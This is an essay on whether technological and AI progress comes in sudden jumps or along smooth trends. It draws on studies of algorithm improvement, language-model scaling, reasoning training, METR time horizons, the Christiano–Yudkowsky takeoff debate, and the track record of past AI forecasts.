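Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that searching for jumps can't show how common they are. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities, and read about each. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* includes some of his verdicts, with printing, petroleum and spaceflight rated as big discontinuities, rail transport as medium and robotics as small.

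To compare this with AI Impacts' finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump, Sempere assumed that a third of the big jumps he had found would pass that stricter test. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. For technologies that do have such a jump, he estimated the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%. He raised the 10% to about 30% for AI, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment.

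His second objection, which runs counter to the first, was that insisting on robust jumps excludes real ones that left poor records. He gave the fall in book prices after Gutenberg as an example. AI Impacts did find a sharp fall, but an earlier one, apparently due to paper replacing parchment, had been about as large. It also found that the doubling time of book production dropped from 104 years to 43. The count of jumps therefore depends on whether a reader classes that change as a jump or a steeper slope.

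Sempere's method has the opposite weakness, since it relies on one person's impression of each technology. He suspected himself of seeing too many jumps. An AI Impacts researcher replied that eight of his technologies were also in their survey. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found only three by measurement. The researcher added that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so it has many chances to include a jump. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

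### Algorithms in six domains

Ships and bridges may be a poor guide to software, which can improve as soon as somebody has an idea. In a 2013 study of algorithms in six domains, Grace found that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. The gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

| Domain | Typical progress |
|---|---|
| SAT solving (logical formulas) | 5–15% a year in competitions |
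| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year |
| Physics simulation | Roughly half from hardware, half from software |
| Mixed integer programming (planning and scheduling problems) | Speed doubled each year |
| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply, with recent faster progress in some vision tasks |

Grace's SAT data give a direct measure of selection bias. Competition results showed slow progress, while surveys that picked their test problems afterwards showed significantly faster progress on the same task. She trusts competitions more because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows which ones will become easy. She also warns that she noticed her examples from physics and integer programming because they had improved so much.

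The improvement of 5–15% a year is smooth partly because it averages very uneven gains on individual formulas. If a new solver is a hundred times faster on one formula in ten and no faster on the others, only users with those formulas see a jump. A score averaged over many tasks is usually smoother than the score on any one of them, so we should expect more jumps on narrower benchmarks.

Even the averages sometimes jumped. In chess, the new program Deep Rybka 3 was probably responsible for part of the 2008 leap. In integer programming, one version of the commercial program CPLEX in the late 1990s was about ten times as fast as the version before it. Its developers had gone through decades of published theory and added techniques that nobody had put into commercial software. Speed was doubling every year, so a tenfold gain equaled a little over three years of progress, which is still a modest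 jump by AI Impacts' standards.

### Half of all algorithm families barely improved

Six domains are a small sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 algorithm families, each consisting of the known methods for one problem, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

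They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, $n$. The table shows the effect of replacing a method that needs $n^2$ steps with one that needs $n \log_2 n$. The last column assumes that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months.

| Size of problem | Speed-up | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 times | 10 years |
| 1 million | 50,000 times | 23 years |
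| 1 billion | 33 million times | 37 years |

This is why Neil Thompson says in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware when problems grow to billions or trillions of data points. The gain also comes all at once, when someone publishes the better method. Sherry and Thompson average such steps into yearly rates, so their percentages show how much each algorithm family improved but little about how abruptly it did so.

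One of the fastest-improving algorithm families solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. After the statistician Ulf Grenander raised the problem in 1977, he and others soon cut the number of steps from about $n^3$ with the obvious method to $n^2$, $n \log n$ and finally $n$. For a list of a million numbers, the last method takes a trillion times fewer steps than the first. That equals 60 years of hardware progress under the table's assumption, but hardly anyone had worked on the problem before 1977.

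Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, an online companion to the study, compares this family with others that improved more slowly than hardware. The improvement rates of just four families differ by orders of magnitude, so an average of a few case studies is unlikely to represent the whole field. This applies to Grace's six domains, and even more to four famous cases from AI.

Step counts can also suggest a jump that no user sees. Multiplying two tables of $n \times n$ numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ steps. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method that needs only about $n^{2.376}$, which suggests a speedup of more than 300 times for tables 10,000 numbers wide. But the formula leaves out a constant factor so large that the method would be faster only on tables too big for any computer. Theorists had lowered the exponent to 2.371 by 2024, again with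 no effect on practical software. CPLEX, by contrast, became ten times faster on real problems, although the worst case for integer programming did not improve.

### Christiano's estimate of 10%

In the online discussion that followed his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on problems that people care about. He thought the share falls as one becomes stricter about what counts as caring. He was replying to a commenter who had suggested that new algorithms are a natural source of jumps, since a better method can replace $n^2$ steps with far fewer. Christiano said that big jumps are rare even on problems with few researchers and little money. In most cases, he thought, people find a decent method quickly and then improve it slowly. He added that his knowledge of the subject wasn't very deep.

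A commenter offered sorting as a counterexample. Insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time, needs about $n^2$ steps, while merge sort needs about $n \log n$. But the history doesn't show the fast method replacing the slow one. The US census of 1890 already used an efficient way of sorting punched cards, and in 1945 John von Neumann wrote down merge sort for computers and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down insertion sort. The commenter, who had supplied these dates, conceded that a better algorithm usually doesn't make performance jump, apart from the first quick step to a decent method.

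That exception matters for the four AI cases. Deep Q-learning was arguably the first decent method for learning Atari games from the screen, and Monte Carlo tree search was the first that let Go programs make good use of fast computers. If jumps mostly happen when a problem gets its first decent method, their frequency depends on how often researchers take up problems that lack one.

Christiano's 10% is close to AI Impacts' 16%, but the agreement is weak support for either number, because they measure different things and Christiano's is a guess. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, in trends it had chosen because they seemed prone to jumps. Christiano used a lower threshold for problems with more people working on them, so a fairly small step on those problems would count as big. Nobody has measured the share for a representative set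 of problems.

Another participant agreed that jumps make up a small share of progress but thought that share was the wrong thing to look at. They argued that a few new technologies have enormous effects, as cars did on the horse trade, and that someone relying on that trade's usual rate of change would have had no warning. Christiano replied to the same example that many poor cars came before good ones, so the change was slow for anyone watching cars.

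In the AI cases, the jump made up well over 10% of progress, as expected for examples people remember for their jumps. The winning ImageNet error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and about 25% of that fall, on a logarithmic scale, came in AlexNet's year. On the small Go board, programs gained 850 Elo points from 2006 to 2010, 650 of them (76%) in the first year of Monte Carlo tree search. Both periods start shortly before the jump, which further raises its share.

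## Do language models advance in steps or along a smooth curve?

On broad measures, language models have improved along a fairly smooth curve that became steeper after 2023. But much of the improvement came from a few large changes, especially the Transformer design in 2017 and, in 2024, training models to reason. A single large change can produce a smooth curve if its benefit keeps growing with compute.

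### An estimate of steady progress

Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models in 2024. They collected results for hundreds of models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold by this estimate. Progress seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas.

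Ho's model partly assumed this smoothness. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he concedes that it made the quality of algorithms grow exponentially with time and treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth might therefore be as much as nine times slower.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a Transformer with only 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text).

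| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary) | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

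They then undid four of the changes at once, all except AdamW. If the separate gains multiplied, efficiency would have fallen by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

At this small scale, including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts (networks that use only some of their weights for each word) raises the combined gain over the older LSTM design from 7.9-fold to about 76-fold. That is still only about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain.

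### One change at different scales

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each design. If $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the loss above its lowest possible value was roughly

$$\text{Transformer: } 74.9\,C^{-0.089} \qquad \text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

This Transformer is an early version without later refinements. Its loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so the LSTM needs more and more extra compute to match it. Setting the two expressions equal gives the figures below, which are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

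| Operations used by the Transformer | Operations an LSTM needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 6.5 |
| $10^{17}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 29 |
| $10^{19}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 130 |
| $10^{22}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 1,300 |

A researcher who tested the Transformer at $10^{15}$ operations would find a useful but unremarkable improvement. Each tenfold increase in compute then roughly doubles that improvement, even without new ideas.

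A change in how developers divide compute between network size and text also saves more compute at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger networks. With 100 times the compute, this meant training a network 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that network size and text should grow about equally, which in this case means roughly tenfold each. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations and about 18 at $10^{24}$.

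Their reconstruction of the total gain over an LSTM at 2023 compute ($1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations) is as follows:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

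On this account, most of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from the growing benefits of two old ones. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. For the same series of recent models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

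The total is much less certain than the pattern. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put it at 6,930. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the revised figure to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the losses measured at $10^{16}$ operations. But the two large changes account for most of the gain in every variant. Ho's earlier statistical model also gave a 60-fold gain for the Transformer, close to the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017.

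### Better data and other replies

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper may understate the role of scale. The paper assigned mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2, but other studies found gains that grow with compute, with estimates of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations and 20 at $10^{20}$. Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations.

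Another objection is that the experiments could not detect the benefit of better training data, because they measured every model's loss on the same collection of text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data was the main source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining seven public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At $10^{19}$ operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

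Ho thinks both data and scale-dependence matter. He points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. His best guess is now a 10-fold gain per year from algorithms and data together, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That range is too wide to show whether progress was smooth from one year to the next.

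### Training models to reason

Reasoning training is the nearest recent parallel to AdaBoost, AlexNet and the other cases. OpenAI released the first model trained this way, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. During training, they attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reinforcement learning makes them more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

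The gain on some tests was abrupt. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, while o1 solved 74%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models to their scores, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On a set of very difficult science questions, it would need about nine times GPT-4o's compute, although reasoning training itself probably added less than 20%. Across several models and tests, the central estimate for this multiple was about 10, within a range of 1 to 100.

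If training compute grows 4.1-fold per year, a 10-fold gain equals 1.6 years of growth. The full version of o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and subtracting those months puts it about one year ahead of trend. The lead shrinks to about four months if algorithms were also improving at Ho's original rate. By this measure, reasoning training was a smaller jump than AlexNet, which was three to six years ahead of its trend, but it affected far more tasks. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

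Part of the gain comes from using extra compute each time someone runs the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasons at length. Epoch AI compared its scores with and without this extra reasoning and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the extra text.

As in the older cases, the ingredients of reasoning training already existed. Researchers had been prompting models to write out their steps since 2022, and reinforcement learning is decades old. But reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, which is why deep Q-learning failed on Montezuma's Revenge. A model that solves one problem in a million will probably learn nothing from a thousand attempts, whereas a model that solves one in ten will have about a hundred successes to learn from. Millidge thinks reasoning training began to work when ordinary language models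 became good enough to succeed often enough to learn. Forethought also expects the benefit of reasoning training to grow with scale, but knows of no experiment that has measured this cleanly.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers record how long each task takes skilled people and then fit a curve for the model's chance of success:

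$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), models' time horizon doubled about every 6.5 months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 131 days from 2023 on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a 10-fold increase per year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

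In this record, reasoning training appears as a gradual increase in the rate of growth rather than a sudden jump. METR originally estimated o1-preview's horizon at roughly 20 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out three months earlier without reasoning training. Growth sped up over the following two years, as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes part of the recent acceleration to AI systems that help with the research.

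The smooth curve describes progress on verifiable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

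### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling-off fitted METR's data just as well. They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

They then treated a model's horizon as the product of two factors, one for the base model and one for reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The base model's curve had its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. A series of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth as long as each new one starts before the previous one levels off. If five inventions each raise performance tenfold over two years, one after another, performance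 grows almost steadily for ten years and then stops growing.

The single curve implied a ceiling of about four hours, because an S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point and horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports longer horizons for two later models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues had not included, reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise, but even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

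The two-part forecast took longer to fail. On METR's old trend, horizons would have reached roughly five hours by July 2026. The reasoning factor could at most double after its inflection point, and the base factor was already levelling off, so the forecast could not go above about 10 to 12 hours. The 27 hours in METR's November update is more than twice that.

This comparison isn't exact, because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, enough to reduce 27 hours to about 12. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis, so it is a better guide here. It shows no plateau, but a slowdown that began in the summer would hardly affect a rate fitted over a longer period.

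Other forecasts of a slowdown have not come true so far either. After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, growth would fall back from 10-fold a year. In November 2026 it was still 10-fold a year.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their dates were wrong, but their explanation may still be right. If growth comes from a series of techniques that each level off, it will continue only while new ones keep arriving, and METR's curve can't be used to predict when they will stop arriving.

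### Why single benchmarks jump

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

A steady improvement could produce this leap. At 3%, the odds of a correct answer are about 1 to 32. At 95.8%, they are about 23 to 1. Suppose the odds improved at a constant rate over the 18 months, which means multiplying by nine every six months. The scores would then be:

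| Months after May 2025 | Odds of a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 12 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 18 | 23 | 95.8% |

The middle six months cover half of the scale, although nothing special happens then. METR's formula behaves the same way, because the success rate on any one task climbs quickly as the horizon passes that task's length.

A broad index looks smoother because its easy and hard tests reach this steep stretch at different times. Developers also focus on tests that attract attention, which can speed up progress on one benchmark but barely affect the others. But a change that raises scores on nearly every test at once, as reasoning training did, can still show up in the index.

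### Are sudden abilities an effect of the scoring?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed dozens of tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent". Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring created most of the suddenness. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. Schaeffer's team also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

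The strongest evidence for steps is the 2024 study that still found sharp rises with continuous scores. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same training loss, which suggests that some jumps reflect a real threshold in what the models had learned.

An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one. A program that is 95% correct may not run, so its user sees no benefit until the last errors are gone. For that user the jump is real, even if the model's accuracy on each line of code had improved gradually for years.

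## How should a forecast allow for the next jump?

A sensible forecast extends the current trend and adds a yearly chance of a sudden gain. The arithmetic is easy, but how large that chance should be for AI is very uncertain. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about its size because they have different ideas of what makes progress smooth.

### The case for smooth progress

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in November 2021, Christiano summarized his view in two claims that he considers typically but not always true. If a task is worth a lot of money, many people will work on it. If many people are working on it and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump would surprise him, because somebody should already have found the easy gains. He ranks fields by how crowded they are, with learning Atari games from little play near the bottom and computer vision in 2021 near the top.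 He expects AI that transforms the economy to come from a field far more crowded than any of these.

New technologies can fit this picture too. Christiano thinks most of them start out worse than the ones they later replace, as early cars did. In a small field, nobody notices a new technology until it overtakes the old one. In a large field, people invest in it well before then, so forecasters can watch it catch up.

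Christiano's test for the whole economy is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, so even his "slow takeoff" would be extremely fast.

A smooth curve can also fail this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example where AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. In the year that starts with AI and human output equal, at 1 unit each, the total rises from 2 units to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total went from about 1 to 2 in those four years, and the economy just about passes the test. If AI output grew any faster than threefold a year, the economy would fail without a jump. Tom Davidson's model, which Astral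 Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes, is also continuous, but in it AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

### The case for a missing piece

In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky denied that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights must have 95% of the ability. He noted that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. He also asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

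His clearest example is a nuclear pile, in which each neutron produces on average $k$ new ones. Suppose two piles each start with 1,000 neutrons, and their values of $k$ differ by 0.2%. After 10,000 generations, the pile with $k = 0.999$ has on average less than one neutron left, while the pile with $k = 1.001$ has about 22 million.

Yudkowsky also argues that people choose smooth trends in hindsight. Some measure of progress will always turn out to have been continuous, but nobody knows in advance which one matters. An example in Astral Codex Ten has an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

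Yudkowsky points out that human brains are not very different in design from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spaceships. Christiano replies that natural selection did not optimize chimpanzees for technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas AI developers want useful systems and will look for such improvements early. Yudkowsky answers that small changes with enormous effects must still exist. He is right that the example proves they are possible, but a single case under such different conditions is weak evidence of how often AI developers will find one.

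*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons why a technology might jump. Few people may have worked on it, as with powered flight, or it may not work at all until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. Christiano's rule deals with the first reason. The second could produce a jump however many people work on the technology, so the dispute depends largely on whether advanced AI also won't work until every part is in place.

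### Where a field ends

One commenter on the debate objected that Christiano's rule depends on how broadly one defines a field. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of the rule could therefore say that the winners had been working in a field with few people in it.

Others replied that progress in broader fields should be smoother, because jumps in their many parts average out. This answers the objection only if no part matters much more than the rest. The atomic bomb might be a modest step in an average over all military technologies, but its effects were large. To avoid making excuses after a jump, a forecaster can at least choose the measure beforehand and count everyone whose work might improve it. For Go in 2014, that count would still have been unclear, since it could have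 included only a handful of Go programmers or everyone improving neural networks.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments for a jump in progress around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. Another argument is that once one AGI exists, its owners can run a huge number of copies. But all software can be copied this way, and the copies normally replace a slightly worse program that is already widely used.

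AI Impacts found no argument strong enough to raise the chance of a large jump in AI above the rate for technology in general, which it considered extremely low. It based that rate on about five confirmed examples, far fewer than it found in its later survey of 38 trends. AI Impacts also says that a substantial recent jump in AI, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would make further jumps more likely. The gain from Monte Carlo tree search on the small Go board might be large enough to qualify, but it dates from 2006.

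### A trend with random jumps

The simplest model combines a steady trend with jumps that occur at random times, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of at least one jump in $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

With one jump every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in five years is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. If each jump is worth three years of trend, the expected shift is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ years. The actual shift in this model is always a multiple of three years, with a 61% chance of no shift, a 30% chance of three years and a 9% chance of six or more. The table shows how much these results depend on the rate.

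| Average time between jumps | At least one in five years | Two or more | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 15% | 1% | 0.5 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 9% | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 63% | 26% | 3 years |
| 3 years | 81% | 50% | 5 years |

Jumps also vary in size. Suppose nine out of ten are worth one year and the tenth is worth 21. The average is still three years, so at one jump per decade the expected shift over five years is still 1.5 years. But 70% of that figure now comes from the large jumps, and there is only a 5% chance of a large jump within five years. A planner who prepares for the expected shift will usually prepare for too much, but will be far underprepared if a large jump occurs.

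A trend fitted to a long record already includes the jumps in that record, so adding the expected shift would count jumps twice and make the forecast too high. The forecaster should instead keep the trend's central estimate and widen the range, especially on the side of faster progress. The forecaster should add the full shift only if the trend was fitted to a period without jumps.

We can't estimate the rate of jumps from these four cases, because they were picked for being jumps. If they were the only jumps in AI in the 20 years from 1995 to 2015, the rate would be one every five years, and the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 63%. If they were instead the only jumps among 40 benchmarks, each followed for 20 years, the rate for a single benchmark would be one every 200 years, and the five-year chance would be 2.5%. Even if the cases hadn't been picked this way, four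 events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% interval would run from one every 18 years to one every two years.

### What past forecasts got wrong

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, said it would take "maybe ten years" for a program to beat a professional without a handicap, though he added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo did it about a year and a half later. Angela Guess quotes Coulom as saying afterwards that "it happened faster than I thought". The table compares his estimate with other forecasts from around these events.

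| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go | Extrapolation | 4 years | about 5 years |
| Coulom, 2014: win over a Go professional | Judgement | 10 years | about 1.5 years |
| Brundage, January 2017: best median Atari score that year | Extrapolation | 300–500% | 434% |
| Contest, 2021: competition mathematics (MATH) in June 2022 | Paid forecasters | 12.7% | 50.3% |
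| Same contest: exam questions (MMLU) | Paid forecasters | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Same contest: recognising actions in video | Paid forecasters | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Same contest: images altered to fool the program | Paid forecasters | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Brundage made his Atari forecasts by drawing a straight line and an exponential curve through earlier scores and judging by eye. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) counts the forecast in the table as correct, but warns that the 434% came from Ape-X, which used far more compute and play than earlier programs. Rainbow, with resources comparable to those of earlier programs, scored 223%, well below his range. His curve matched the record because developers used more compute and play, and it would have overestimated the gain from algorithms alone.

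Seven of the 11 forecasts he grades for 2017 came true. In the other four, he overestimated progress on a difficult Atari game, speech recognition, the strategy game StarCraft and transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned on one task to do another. He blames some of these errors on trusting a few optimistic experts and on mistaking a fashionable topic for one about to succeed.

He graded himself with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. He reports 0.22, but that includes a forecast he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21. If the three forecasts about Atari scores had to hold at equal compute, all three would fail and the score would be 0.30, worse than always saying 50%.

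The forecasts from the contest in the table were wrong in the other direction. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the contest in August 2021, when the best program solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH. The forecasters expected 52% by June 2025. Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, reached 50.3% on the day the 2022 forecasts closed, almost three years early. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score even in 2026. Extrapolation might have failed too, because accuracy on MATH had risen very slowly as models grew.

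The next year's forecasts were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that his own forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. He had listed the likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. He ranks his forecasts about level with those of the public forecasting site Metaculus and ahead of those made by AI experts in a separate tournament. He places "superforecasters", generalists with good records on other subjects, behind the AI experts. In that tournament's first round, the superforecasters' upper limit for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because they had missed Minerva's result. The record had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

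Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. That is true of many benchmarks but not of AI forecasts in general. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias in the forecasts, which were too low for benchmarks and too high for compute and the number of publications. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the typical forecast was close on two tests of research ability but too low on operating a computer (60% predicted, 72.6% achieved) and on cybersecurity problems (62% predicted, 82% achieved).

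Individual surprises are also weak evidence against a set of forecasts. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of mastering all Atari games by 2021, and AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged that this had probably become feasible by about then. But the survey asked about 32 milestones, and if the experts' 10% dates were accurate, about three should have arrived by those dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the whole list and found the forecasts about right overall.

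### Signs that could have given warning

**A new benchmark.** The ImageNet contest was two years old when AlexNet won it, and the Atari benchmark and MATH were both about 18 months old when their scores jumped. Early scores on a new test often come from a few quick attempts, which leaves room for a large gain. But of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, only MATH had a jump of this size in the first year, and scores on the one with altered images fell short of the forecast. Calculating a proper false-alarm rate would require a list of all new benchmarks, including forgotten ones.

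Three of the four jumps involved an old idea and cheaper compute. That sign is nearly always present, though, because compute keeps getting cheaper and most ideas are old. It is more useful if someone tests whether the method still improves steeply with extra compute, as Go programs did in 2007, when doubling the number of playouts on the full board still added hundreds of Elo points.

**Progress can speed up when a small field gains investment.** Anyone who knew the size of DeepMind's Go team could have expected faster progress, but DeepMind did not publish its plans. Public enthusiasm is a poor substitute for that information. Brundage relied on enthusiasm to forecast progress in transfer learning and on an optimistic expert to forecast progress in speech recognition, and both forecasts failed.

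**Early results on a small version of a task can signal a coming jump.** Neural networks did well on small images before ImageNet, and Monte Carlo tree search succeeded on the small Go board first. Ten months before AlphaGo beat a professional, two groups had published networks that could play Go without looking ahead. Brundage's forecasts give a rough idea of how often such signals are false alarms. Four of them extended promising early results, and two of those came true within the year. One that failed was about Montezuma's Revenge, where a single training run had far exceeded the human score but nobody could reproduce the result reliably.

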